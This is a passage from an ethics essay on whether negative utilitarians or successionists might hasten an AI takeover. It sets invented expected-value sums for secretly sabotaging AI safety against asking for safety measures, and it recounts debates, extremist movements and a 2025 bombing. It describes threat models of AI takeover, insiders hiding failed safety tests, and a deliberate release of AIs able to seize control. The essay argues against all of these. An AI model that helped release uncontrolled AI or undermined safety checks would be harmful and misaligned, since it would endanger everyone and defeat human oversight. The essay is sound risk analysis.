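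When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats can expect the other to do the same next time, so cooperating is often in both parties' interest. This reason to cooperate is weakest for someone who expects their next move to be the last, and a takeover that kills everyone would end all future dealings. Tomasik compares the race to build the first generally intelligent AI to a game played only once, but adds that the parties can cooperate or cheat at many steps along the way.

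### Sabotage or a safety request

With the same invented figures, one can compare sabotage with asking for a safety measure. Sabotage moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from human control to a takeover by an indifferent AI, and so lowers expected suffering by

0.001 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.0006

Alternatively, the negative utilitarian asks an AI developer to adopt a fail-safe measure that would cut the chance of the worst outcomes from 1% to 0.8%, leaving humans in control instead. The developer has a 10% chance of agreeing. Expected suffering falls by

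0.1 × 0.002 × (100 − 1) = 0.0198

The request does about 33 times as much good as the sabotage, although it will probably fail. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain from sabotage | Gain from the request |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.0006 | 0.0198 |
| A takeover ends all suffering | 0.0010 | 0.0198 |
| The worst outcomes score 4 instead of 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
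| The request has a 0.3% chance of success instead of 10% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| The measure cuts the worst outcomes to 0.994% instead of 0.8% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Sabotage adds 3.3 points to a takeover instead of 0.1 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Sabotage also moves 0.001 points from human control to the worst outcomes | −0.0004 | 0.0198 |

The result depends mostly on the figure of 100 and the size of the cut. It is very optimistic to think that a developer could remove a fifth of the risk by agreeing to one request. The request would still do better than sabotage if any one of its figures were much lower, but not if all of them were. With the worst outcomes at 25, a 2% chance of success and a cut of 0.05 points, it would gain only 0.00024, less than half as much as sabotage. But one person is unlikely to be able to add 0.1 points to the chance of a takeover, and the last row shows how little it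 takes for sabotage to backfire.

A negative utilitarian might also try both sabotage and making requests of the developer. The comparison counts against sabotage only if sabotage makes the developer less likely to grant a request, which it would if the developer found out. Even then, the developer might adopt a good safety measure regardless of who proposed it. Sabotage would most hurt requests that depend on trust, such as those for access to unreleased models or a say in safety decisions.

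Offering help in return can make a developer more likely to agree to a request. Suppose the developer values human control at 100, a takeover at 0 and the worst outcomes at −100. The measure is then worth 0.002 × 200 = 0.4 to the developer. If the developer would lose 0.5 in money and delay, it will refuse. If suffering-focused researchers do some of the work and reduce that loss to 0.3, the developer gains 0.1 by accepting. The researchers lower expected suffering by 0.198, so the trade is worthwhile for them too, unless they could have done more good with that time.

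### Doubt about the theory and about oneself

Someone who finds strict negative utilitarianism convincing may still be wrong about it, and a takeover can't be undone if they change their mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons to take other people's values seriously. You would have held those values if you'd had different genes and a different upbringing. You may still come to hold them after new arguments or experiences. What others believe is also some evidence of what you would believe if you were better informed.

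Even modest doubt can change the decision. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in strict negative utilitarianism and 10% in a view on which losing the human future would be a great loss. On the first view, replacing human control with a takeover gains 0.6. If the second view puts the loss at L on the same scale, the average is

0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × L

This is negative when L is greater than 5.4, so hastening looks wrong if, on the second view, losing the human future is more than 5.4 times as bad as the suffering that future would contain. An optimist about the future could easily think it is.

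But nobody knows how to put two moral theories on the same scale. A negative utilitarian could choose a scale on which L is 2, and the calculation would then favor hastening. If L has no upper limit, even a second theory with a one in a million chance of being true could decide the result. The calculation is irrelevant to someone who is certain of negative utilitarianism, though such certainty would be hard to justify when philosophers disagree so much. The Center treats moral uncertainty as an extra reason to cooperate and considers its other reasons strong enough without it.

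People also have grounds to distrust their own reasoning when it favors taking part in mass killing. Suppose 10,000 people must each decide whether to do something terrible for the greater good, and it would be right in 100 of these cases. If each person judges correctly 95% of the time, 95 people rightly decide to act and 495 wrongly do. Anyone who decides to act should therefore think there is an 84% chance that they are wrong, even though their judgment is usually reliable.

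This depends heavily on how rarely such acts are right. If they were right half the time, only 5% of the people who decided to act would be mistaken, and a convinced negative utilitarian may think hastening a takeover is that kind of act. But people who have talked themselves into mass killing for a greater good have a terrible record, and most of them felt sure of their reasons. Someone who plans to kill everyone also especially needs criticism but can't easily ask others to check the plan.

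An ethical injunction is a rule that a person follows even when they calculate that breaking it would do more good. The Center recommends Yudkowsky's defence of such rules. It treats the rule against trashing other people's values as a weak injunction, less strict than the rules against lying and stealing, because nobody can avoid sometimes acting against what others value. An injunction against killing would presumably be much stricter. Following it means not killing even in the rare cases where killing really would be best, which is worthwhile only if a person who believes they have found such a case is more likely to be wrong than right.

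### People who reason alike

If two people make decisions in exactly the same way and face the same choice, each can expect the other to do whatever they do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that such people should cooperate even if they meet only once and can't punish each other, an idea he called superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the section on superrationality in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, doubts that it applies to most dealings between humans, because people don't think that much alike. It probably has nothing to do with whether someone decides to pull a stranger out of the water.

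Oesterheld thinks the idea is more promising if the universe, or a multiverse, is large enough to contain many agents who think about such decisions exactly as you do but have different values. If you respect other values here, you have reason to expect that those agents will respect yours where they live. A negative utilitarian who helped an AI wipe out humanity would have reason to expect distant agents to ignore suffering whenever preventing it conflicted with their own goals. Since negative utilitarians care about suffering wherever it occurs, this could matter to them more than anything that happens on Earth.

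This argument requires a very large universe, enough agents who reason alike, and a decision theory that lets you treat your own choice as evidence about theirs. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies the idea to people who care about events too far away for anyone here to affect. The paper says that its claims are speculative, that confidence in any particular one is low, and that future decision-makers will probably be better placed to use the idea because they will know more about which other values exist. It would be rash to rely on this argument alone to stop anyone, but unlike most arguments, it also applies to people whom nobody is watching.

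### The exchange between Shulman and Knutsson

In September 2019, two people with very different views argued about how strong reasons like these are. The discussion began when richard_ngo asked utilitarians on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), whether they accepted the implications of Knutsson's examples, in which someone kills everyone and replaces them with happier beings.

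Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future and the risks of AI, replied that he wasn't a utilitarian and rejected the killing. His main objection was contractarian, meaning it appealed to rules people with different aims could agree on. He also thought utilitarians had practical reasons to commit to never doing such things, because they would gain more from cooperating with the rest of society than from fighting it. He added that even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happier beings would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" to refuse to leave the existing ones a single galaxy out of billions. A negative utilitarian could make a similar concession by tolerating one inhabited galaxy and trying to prevent suffering in all the others.

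Knutsson asked about a totalitarian leader so powerful that they had no tactical need to consider other people's wishes or trade with anyone. He also doubted that everyone can commit themselves in this way, and pointed out that it isn't enough if most people can. He then imagined a ruthless dictator who had made no commitment and could now kill and replace everyone, and asked whether making the commitment at that moment would really be best by the utilitarian standard.

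Shulman answered that even a dictator in complete control of Earth would have practical reasons for restraint. The dictator might be living in a computer simulation built to learn how other civilisations behave, or might one day meet aliens. The dictator's choice could also be evidence of what rulers with other ideologies would do on other planets. He conceded that the example could be changed to remove all these reasons, leaving a dictator who would commit atrocities. But he thought this gave everyone else a reason to keep such people from gaining power while that was still possible. He thought this applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians, since they see no intrinsic good in any life, however much the person living it values it.

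Shulman then suggested that people with extreme views who can't reliably change their own psychology could visibly refrain from seeking unaccountable power to harm others. They could also make such power harder to get, by transferring power to people with less radical views, or by being open with those people and accountable to them. This has an advantage over a private resolution, because other people can check whether someone has given up power but not whether they have sincerely changed their mind.

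Knutsson's reply didn't discuss these steps. He called Shulman's remaining reasons for restraint complicated and speculative. Killing everyone could still become the best option, he said, if the chance of living in a simulation were too low to matter or a discovery about the universe made distant agents less important. He also thought Shulman had counted too few views as dangerous. By the same reasoning, people should worry about many other consequentialists, and about anyone who thinks that killing is sometimes right for a greater goal and that the far future matters enormously. He repeated that negative utilitarianism is no worse off than traditional utilitarianism in such cases.

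Knutsson is right that Shulman's practical reasons can't guarantee restraint, and Shulman largely granted this. But Shulman's suggestion doesn't require such a guarantee. If a theory might imply that a sufficiently powerful person should kill everyone, people who hold it have a reason to reassure others before anyone gets that much power. This applies to every view on Knutsson's longer list. However, the suggestion relies on volunteers, and someone who hoped to end humanity would be the least likely to volunteer, or might only pretend to.

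### Someone who can act alone and unseen

Knutsson's dictator illustrates a more general objection, that these reasons against hastening a takeover depend on how others would react or what one might lose. Someone who could act alone, unseen and with certain success wouldn't need to trade or worry about backlash or revenge. Doubt about negative utilitarianism, distrust of one's own reasoning and superrational cooperation would still be reasons not to act, but a confident enough person could dismiss them.

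The Center on Long-Term Risk argues against secretly undermining other people's values, because one slip could ruin a reputation and deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. It thinks the best policy is to become someone who really wants to help people with other values, and admits there may be "a little bit of faith" in this. It also takes the near-universal appeal of rules like the Golden Rule as a sign that they work. However, rules that work well in everyday dealings may not fit a single act that ends all such dealings.

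Even a small chance of discovery can make secret sabotage counterproductive. In the example above, sabotage gains 0.0006, but its discovery would lose 0.0198 if it made the developer reject the safety request. Sabotage therefore does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above about 3%. If suffering-focused groups had five such requests under consideration and discovery would lead to the rejection of all five, the threshold would be about 0.6%. Few people could be that sure of keeping a secret, especially since influencing AI development usually means working with colleagues. But this argument loses its force as the chance of discovery approaches zero.

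Many people will feel that the argument misses the point, because killing everyone seems wrong for what it does to the victims, whether or not anyone finds out. Knutsson made the related point in richard_ngo's thread that advice about what sensible utilitarians should commit to doesn't settle whether it would be right for a dictator who had never heard of utilitarianism to kill everyone out of hatred.

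A person who accepts a firm prohibition on killing has the same reason to refuse with or without witnesses, and doesn't need to estimate anyone's reaction. Another case in the thread suggests that consent matters a good deal here. The commenter Wei Dai imagined a universe in which almost everyone is a utilitarian and people could give up their lives to make room for happier beings. A second commenter found this much less repugnant than Knutsson's cases, because the people would be acting on their own beliefs and wouldn't necessarily be harming others. The usual prohibition on killing is likewise mainly about killing people who want to live.

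A negative utilitarian can adopt such a prohibition only as a personal rule that they expect to reduce suffering, so they will have a reason to drop it if they become certain enough that breaking it would reduce suffering more. People who are especially concerned about suffering but also hold a rule against killing that doesn't depend on its effect on suffering don't have this problem, although others still have to trust that they hold the rule.

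The practical reasons to cooperate also count against some things that a ban on killing permits, such as withholding useful safety research, spreading hostility towards people who want humanity to survive, or refusing every compromise. Someone who takes the gains from trade and the risk of backlash seriously has reasons to avoid all three. But these reasons are weakest for a person who has great power and little need of other people, and that person could do the most harm.

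## Who might act on such a view

Anyone who hastened an AI takeover to end suffering would need a motive, the will to act on it and the means to make a difference. The philosopher Émile Torres, who first published on the subject as Phil Torres, has tried to identify the kinds of people who might want to destroy the world.

### Agents and tools

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) calls a dangerous technology a tool and anything that can choose its own actions an agent. A catastrophe of this kind requires both, but Torres thought researchers had studied the tools closely and said very little about the agents. A world with one doomsday weapon and a population that loves war would be more likely to destroy itself than a world with many such weapons and a gentle population that almost never fights.

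Torres then asks who would press a doomsday button if every citizen had one. To cause extinction on purpose, a person has to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. Most states and political terrorists don't meet both conditions, because they want to hold territory or change society, which requires people. Torres found religious movements that wanted to bring on the end of the world, such as Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, and others whose members killed themselves, such as Heaven's Gate in the United States, but no notable group that had set out to do both.

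The paper lists five types of agent that might cause a catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent AI, individuals with private grudges, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Negative utilitarians aren't among them, though Torres says the list is incomplete. The example closest to their reasoning is an imagined superintelligence whose goal is to eliminate human sadness, and which starts by killing all humans. Torres also mentions people who might deliberately program a superintelligence to be hostile, and would count them as dangerous agents even though the AI did the killing. Someone who hastened a takeover in the hope that everyone would die would be in a similar position.

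Four months later, Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) added negative utilitarians. Citing R. N. Smart's argument, Torres suggested that they might threaten human survival as powerful weapons became available to small groups and individuals. But Torres names no negative utilitarian who has threatened anyone, and infers the danger from what the theory seems to require. As earlier sections showed, people can accept the theory and still have strong practical reasons not to do what Smart's ruler does.

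Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, classifies agents by their aims, regardless of motive. The four aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Negative utilitarians do not fit this list well. War and the collapse of civilisation would leave many survivors in misery, and even human extinction would not satisfy a strict negative utilitarian if wild animals or suffering machines remained.

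Torres also separates terror, where someone causes a catastrophe on purpose, from error, where someone causes it by accident, and thinks far more people could do it by accident. In one example, 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99%. Each extra owner also makes deliberate use more likely, so limiting the number of buttons helps even if nobody can tell which owners are dangerous.

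Nobody can cause an AI takeover with a single act. A person who wants one has to influence a technology that thousands of other people are also shaping, most of whom want something else from it.

### Where a deliberate release belongs

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify AI catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by who intended the killing. If nobody did, the event is unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by whether a state, an institution, one or more individuals, or an AI intended it. An event that fits several classes goes into the earliest one in that order.

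They don't discuss the deliberate release of an unaligned AI as a separate case, but their rule would classify it by who intended the deaths, so events that look exactly the same could fall into different categories. Suppose an employee of an AI company releases such a system in the hope that it will kill everyone, and it does. This is omnicide by an individual, even though the AI may also have intended the killing, because individuals come before AI in the order. If the company's leaders had adopted the release as policy, it would be omnicide by an institution. If the employee had sincerely believed that the AI would treat people well, the event would belong with the cases where only the AI meant to kill, or with the unintentional ones if the AI didn't mean to either.

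Critch and Tsimerman illustrate omnicide by individuals with a story in which people commit atrocities in simulated worlds for fun. Wanting humanity gone becomes a common joke, then a sincere wish for some, and several groups plan attacks with the help of AI. Some members want to punish humanity for its crimes, and some want a fresh start with AI in our place. Others enjoy the ultimate form of power, or want to end what they see as an endless cycle of unhappiness. This last motive is close to negative utilitarianism. But the humans in the story use AI as an assistant, while someone who hastens a takeover leaves the killing to the AI and has much less say in what happens afterwards.

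Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as something to prevent and do not estimate how likely it is. Their taxonomy also leaves out takeovers in which most people survive, some of which would be among the worst outcomes for a negative utilitarian.

### People who want life to end

Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as a group that has openly called for human extinction. The movement wants people to stop having children for the sake of the natural world, and Torres notes that it rejects violence and coercion. But in 2010 James Lee, an armed man with similar hopes, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes discouraging people from having babies, before police shot him dead.

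Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, come closer to the person this worry is about. *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres's June 2025 essay in Truthdig, describes efilism as a mixture of anti-natalism and pro-mortalism. Pro-mortalists think suicide can be justified because it spares a person future suffering, and some think the same of murder. Torres considers negative utilitarianism the basis of efilism, and says efilists would not hesitate to press a button that erased the world. One leading advocate has said that probably anything would be justifiable if it ended suffering tomorrow. The same advocate would hate to see every living thing die in agony, but would accept it if that were the only way to end sentient life.

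Torres guesses that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists. The essay gives no source for this number, but Torres fiercely criticizes everyone who wants humanity gone, and so would be more likely to exaggerate the number than to understate it.

It is less clear that efilists should want an AI takeover. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, such as superintelligent AIs. Efilists want final extinction, but a takeover that killed everyone and left AIs in charge would bring about only terminal extinction. If those AIs felt nothing, efilists might not mind, since they object to suffering, not intelligence. But they would have to be confident that the AIs felt nothing and would never create anything that did, which is the weak point of premise 3.

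The Extinctionist movement presents itself as much more orderly. According to *Extinctionism*, an introduction by one of its activists, the movement began in 2024, works within the law and opposes violence and self-harm. It wants an organised transition to non-existence for as much life as possible. Until then, it wants humanity to stay strong and healthy, because it relies on people to end the suffering of animals first, then of any life elsewhere in the cosmos, and finally of humans. An early AI takeover would ruin this plan by removing the people meant to carry it out.

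Extinctionists also say that any risk of suffering, however small, matters more than the pleasure of those who exist. Someone who believed this would find it hard to accept even a small chance that an AI would fill space with suffering minds.

In less reassuring passages, the writer dismisses the objection that extinction would violate people's consent, and accepts causing suffering when it is necessary to end a larger amount. The writer also calls it pointless to try to convince opponents, which makes it hard to see how a movement that keeps to the law could succeed. The writer admits that some people join because they like extreme ideas or want to see the world destroyed. This is one activist's account, so it can't establish how members behave. Still, a public rule against violence gives members a reason to turn away anyone who proposes it. Argument also does move some people, including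 the writer, who was an anti-natalist who thought Extinctionism would never work, and became an activist in 2025 after failing to answer a stranger's arguments on Reddit.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured several people and destroyed the clinic's building. According to the US Department of Justice, an affidavit attributes the attack to pro-mortalism, anti-natalism and hostility to "pro-life" ideas, and in particular to the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes a recording, apparently by Bartkus, in which the speaker calls himself "anti-life" and calls IVF an extreme example of what he opposes.

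Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials for the attack. OPB reports that the two had met in online anti-natalist forums and bonded over a belief that people shouldn't exist. A federal court in Brooklyn ordered Park's detention that June, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. He died in custody a few weeks after being charged, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so he never stood trial.

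The bomber believed that nobody should exist and acted on that belief, and according to prosecutors another person helped him. Most people who hold this belief don't act on it, and Truthdig points out that Benatar and most other anti-natalists explicitly reject violence.

The Bartkus case is much weaker evidence about negative utilitarians. Torres links Bartkus to negative utilitarianism by calling him an efilist, while the Department of Justice's description is about birth, consent and the value of not existing. Attacking one clinic also makes little sense as a way to minimise suffering, because it was certain to hurt people and could prevent very few births, if any. Someone who had worked through the five-premise argument would have rejected it at premise 4. Bartkus may not have reasoned this way, and people who do may behave quite differently.

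It was not an attempt to hasten an AI takeover either. In the two articles that discuss negative utilitarians, Torres names nobody who has tried to do that. Such an attempt could also be hard to recognise. An engineer who wanted everyone dead could argue for less safety testing by giving the same reasons as a colleague worried about a deadline. Known cases of violence are therefore a poor guide to how many people have tried something less visible.

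### People who would welcome AI successors

Other people like the idea of AI replacing humanity for reasons unrelated to ending suffering. Successionists think the future should belong to AI systems instead of humans. The AI Frontiers essay on total utilitarians mentioned earlier divides successionists into utilitarians and accelerationists. Accelerationists want as much intelligence, complexity and energy use as possible.

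The best-known successionist is probably Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. He has said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, it would be OK for AI to bring about our extinction. He has also said that succession is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it. Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist known online as Beff Jezos, thinks that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay attached to the human form. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Truthdig also quotes Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. His proposal resembles the replacement argument that Knutsson used against classical utilitarians.

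The quotations express opinions about how the future should go, and none includes a plan to kill anyone. Sutton's remark about extinction depends on a large "if". Someone who thinks succession is inevitable has little reason to take personal risks to bring it about, but may not bother to prevent it either.

Torres includes a wider range of people than this. What Torres calls extinction neutralism is the view that it doesn't matter whether humans survive once superior beings have arrived. Torres thinks this would lead to the same result as wanting us gone, because the new beings would have better uses for our resources. Torres gives Ord as an example, since he has written that humanity would probably have to become more than it is today to fulfil its potential, but concedes that Ord never says our species should then disappear. Hoping that our descendants will be very different from us is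 common, and it seems unfair to place Ord so close to someone who would welcome a massacre.

Successionists and negative utilitarians want different things from a takeover. In the table, humans die out in every case.

| After humans die out | Strict negative utilitarian | Total utilitarian | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling but brilliant AIs spread through space, and nothing sentient remains | Best possible result | Total loss of wellbeing | Success |
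| Trillions of AIs live in bliss, and a few million suffer | Worse than an empty universe | Close to ideal | Success, if the AIs are intelligent |
| The AI breaks down, and no life or machines remain | Best possible result | Total loss of wellbeing | Failure |
| Intelligent AIs spread through space and suffer terribly | Disaster | Disaster | Success, by the standard of intelligence alone |

A negative utilitarian and an accelerationist could both be pleased with an AI that felt nothing. But a negative utilitarian who joined an accelerationist project couldn't be sure of getting one, because accelerationists have no particular reason to check whether their AI successors suffer. A total utilitarian would check, but would then try to create as many happy minds as possible, and some of those minds might suffer.

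### How common these attitudes are

According to AI Frontiers, Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals believe AI will be fitter for survival than humans and that we should accept going extinct, as nearly all species eventually do. He estimates that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior and the universe to be better off without us.

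These are one researcher's personal estimates, and the essay mentions no survey behind them. Critch works in the field and presumably talks to many AI professionals, but the people he meets may not be typical, and he may be more likely to remember those who enjoy shocking others. Being comfortable with extinction is also very different from trying to cause it.

There could equally be more successionists than Critch realises, because speaking openly can harm a person's career. AI Frontiers gives the example of Michael Druggan, who worked at the AI company xAI and posted accelerationist opinions on X. Soon afterwards, he announced that he no longer had the job and blamed his posts about AI philosophy. Others may have learned from this to keep their opinions to themselves.

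The essay treats Critch's 10% as people who follow utilitarian logic, and concludes that utilitarians are about twice as common as accelerationists. But thinking that AI will be morally superior doesn't make someone a utilitarian. Someone might believe that AIs deserve the future because they will be more honest or less cruel than people. Neither of Critch's groups consists of negative utilitarians, and his figures don't show how many of them work in AI.

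### The case against total utilitarians in AI companies

The AI Frontiers essay argues that total utilitarians are a greater danger than accelerationists because they seem to have more influence over AI companies, and because their talk of wellbeing sounds kind enough to discuss openly. Its evidence about the companies is mostly people's connections to effective altruism, including former housemates and marriages. These connections are real but reveal little about anyone's views on human extinction. People in effective altruism disagree a great deal about it, and many work to prevent it. The essay quotes nobody at an AI company who favours replacing humans on utilitarian grounds.

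It relies more on what philosophers have written. In a paper on sharing the world with digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They describe a compromise in which these beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium and says the compromise shows what utilitarians prioritize.

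The share humans would keep is larger than it sounds, since 0.01% of the Sun's light is about 200,000 times as much as now reaches the Earth. Shulman also told Knutsson in 2019 that he isn't a utilitarian and thinks it would be monomaniacal to refuse existing people a single galaxy, so his work is odd evidence that utilitarians would sacrifice everyone. However, the essay has a good reply, which is that nobody can guarantee the compromise. If AIs end up with nearly all the power, humans keep their share only as long as the AIs let them.

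The essay also describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians who believe AIs have better values might see this as a terrible mistake that could last for ever, and deliberately release AIs capable of taking control. The AIs might later let humanity die out, but the utilitarians would consider the risk worth taking.

This is a coherent story about how well-meaning people could cause a catastrophe, but the examples offered in support are much milder. Matthew Adelstein has argued that society should hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a think tank that studies AI governance, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. AI Frontiers acknowledges that he was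 comparing AI control with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Both men argued in public, where anyone could object, which is very different from secretly releasing an AI after losing the public argument.

The story also doesn't fit negative utilitarians well. The utilitarians in it release AIs whose values they admire. A negative utilitarian with the same opportunity would have reason to choose an AI that cared about suffering, because an indifferent one might create huge amounts of it. Such a person could still be dangerous, since an AI whose only goal was to minimise suffering might kill everyone. But they would be trying to align an AI with their own values, which calls for more care with its goals.

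### Whether a total utilitarian should mind a takeover

Barnett's point that AIs needn't share human preferences to have valuable lives removes one reason for a total utilitarian to fear an unaligned takeover. It is a fair objection to the assumption that a future without human values must be worthless. But total utilitarians also need to know how much wellbeing each kind of future would contain, and that may depend on a small minority who create wellbeing on purpose.

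Suppose humans stay in control and use 99% of their resources for ordinary purposes, which produce one unit of wellbeing per unit of resources. The other 1% goes to altruists who create minds purely for the sake of good experiences, and get 1,000 units of wellbeing from each unit of resources. The total is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

If AIs used everything for ordinary purposes with the same efficiency, the total would be 1. The human future would be about eleven times as good, even though humans and AIs would use 99% of their resources in the same way. But if 2% of the AIs' resources went to altruists of this kind, the AI total would be 20.98, and a total utilitarian should prefer the AIs.

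The figures are made up, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise thought that minds built for experience could have orders of magnitude more of it than minds built for work. So a total utilitarian needs to know whether humans or unaligned AIs are more likely to include agents who deliberately do good on a large scale. It isn't enough to know that most people are selfish, or that AIs might be sentient. Humans certainly include some such agents. Nobody has observed an unaligned superintelligence, so there is little evidence about whether unaligned AIs would too. A total utilitarian who hastened a takeover would be exchanging a future with some known altruists for one that might have none.

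Negative utilitarians face a similar problem with cruelty. If torment causes a thousand times as much suffering per unit of resources as ordinary activity, a world where sadists use 1% of resources for torment contains about eleven times as much suffering as a world without any. Humans include some sadists too, so this might favour an AI with no interest in anyone's pain, but it would count heavily against one that had learned cruelty from human writing.

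### Motive, will and means together

A rough calculation shows why the number of people who hold an extreme view can be a misleading measure of danger. Multiply the number of people with a motive by the share who would act on it, and by the share of those who could actually affect when or how an AI takeover happened. Take Torres's guess of a few hundred efilists as 300. Suppose that one in 100 would act, and that one in 10,000 of those had real influence over advanced AI. The expected number of dangerous people is then

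300 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

Suppose 20,000 people have jobs that give them some contact with the most advanced AI systems. If Critch's estimates apply to them and his two groups don't overlap, 15% of them, or 3,000, are comfortable with human extinction. Suppose one in 1,000 of these would act to bring it about, a tenth of the share assumed for efilists, but one in 100 of those has enough influence. The expected number of such people is then 0.03, a hundred times the number for efilists.

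The starting figures of 300 and 15% have little outside support, and the other figures have none. But the calculation supports Torres's judgement that people with power in the AI industry are a greater threat than lone attackers such as Bartkus, even if very few of them would act. Influence over AI is so rare among the general public that even much greater extremism there can't make up for it.

The calculation treats motive and means as unrelated, but they may not be. A determined efilist could train as an engineer and apply for a job at an AI company. If one of the three efilists assumed to be willing to act succeeded in this, the expected number would rise from 0.0003 to about 1. However, this person would have to be highly skilled and would need far more patience than Bartkus's attack required, since they would have to hide their intentions for years and keep their conviction while making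 friends who wanted to live.

Letting something happen also takes much less resolve than causing it. An engineer who is comfortable with human extinction, even one who dislikes violence and has no plan, might notice a fault in a safety test and not bother to report it. A negative utilitarian in the same job might hesitate to report it for a different reason. A tired colleague who badly wanted humanity to survive might miss the fault, and such colleagues are probably by far the most common of the three.

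## What AI developers and the safety community can do

An unreported fault in a safety test is equally dangerous whether the engineer was tired or wanted humanity to end. AI companies and people who work on AI safety can try to change what others believe and say, or make any one person's beliefs matter less. The table compares four approaches.

| Response | What it could prevent | What it would cost | Whom it could wrong |
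|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and community norms | People reasoning their way into hastening a takeover | Some openness about pessimistic ideas | Writers who sincerely hold those ideas |
| Caution about publicity | The idea reaching people who wouldn't have thought of it | Public criticism of the idea, and warnings about it | People who don't hear about a risk to their lives |
| Exclusion by belief | Some candid believers gaining influence | Skilled staff, and honesty among those who stay | Many people who would never harm anyone |
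| Safeguards that ignore motive | One person causing a disaster alone, on purpose or by mistake | Money, speed and some confidentiality | Few people, unless monitoring becomes intrusive |

### Guidelines for writing about s-risks

In 2019, effective altruists who cared mainly about suffering and others who cared mainly about humanity's survival tried to agree on how to write about the far future. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote guidelines for the suffering-focused side. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worry about people who combine three characteristics. These people expect the future to contain more bad than good, think one should always do what looks best from one's own perspective even if most others object, and take ideas literally while looking for unconventional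 ways to act on them. Vollmer and colleagues think this combination makes harm much more likely, though it doesn't always lead to it.

Vollmer and colleagues ask writers to focus on practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of on how bad the future could be. Writers who still want to discuss that question should include some of the best arguments against their own view, encourage compromise, and describe suffering graphically only where the point depends on it. Before publishing, they should ask whether their least sophisticated reader might conclude that causing extinction is a good idea. If honesty and cooperation conflict, Vollmer and colleagues want writers to choose honesty.

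A companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), recommends that writers on the other side admit that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and point out when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average. Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, also wants them to mention moral uncertainty and moral trade, because crude consequentialist thinking about cosmic stakes can lead people to do harm. Ord, Bostrom and Shulman endorsed his guidelines, as did Open Philanthropy and several other organisations.

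Under a rule in both documents, effective altruism has no place for anyone who commits or advocates violence that clearly and severely violates common-sense ethics, whatever good they hope to do. Seriously considering or discussing such an act isn't in itself a reason to remove someone, but the organisers want to hear about it early. This seems a sensible way to treat someone who finds the argument for hastening a takeover hard to dismiss, since they can talk about it without losing friends and colleagues.

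However, the rule was designed for more obvious crimes. In one example, a charity director lies to donors. The guidelines condemn this, but the rule doesn't apply because lying isn't violent. An engineer who hid a failed safety test hoping that everyone would die would be attempting mass murder, but colleagues would see only a false report.

### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson had been a researcher at EAF's research institute. In July 2019, after an EAF manager showed him the guidelines, he asked to be taken off the institute's website. He published his criticism that October. He objected that neither document was public, even though EAF intended its guidelines to cover books, talks and academic papers, including those by people it didn't employ. He thought this kind of private coordination damages research and deceives readers who don't know about it. He also pointed out that EAF's guidelines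 suggest citing Beckstead's dissertation, which argues that a long human future would have astronomical value.

Knutsson says a manager at EAF asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, the manager didn't pursue it, and the paper kept its title. Knutsson doesn't accuse anyone at EAF of malice, and says he lacks conclusive evidence for some of his suspicions.

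In July 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. EAF first told him that it couldn't share more and then, by his summary, that it wasn't interested in discussing the matter with him.

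Nobody has confirmed that the grant had such a condition. But in its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave this grant as an example. EAF therefore saw some connection between the guidelines and its funding, but this is a much weaker claim than saying a funder paid for silence.

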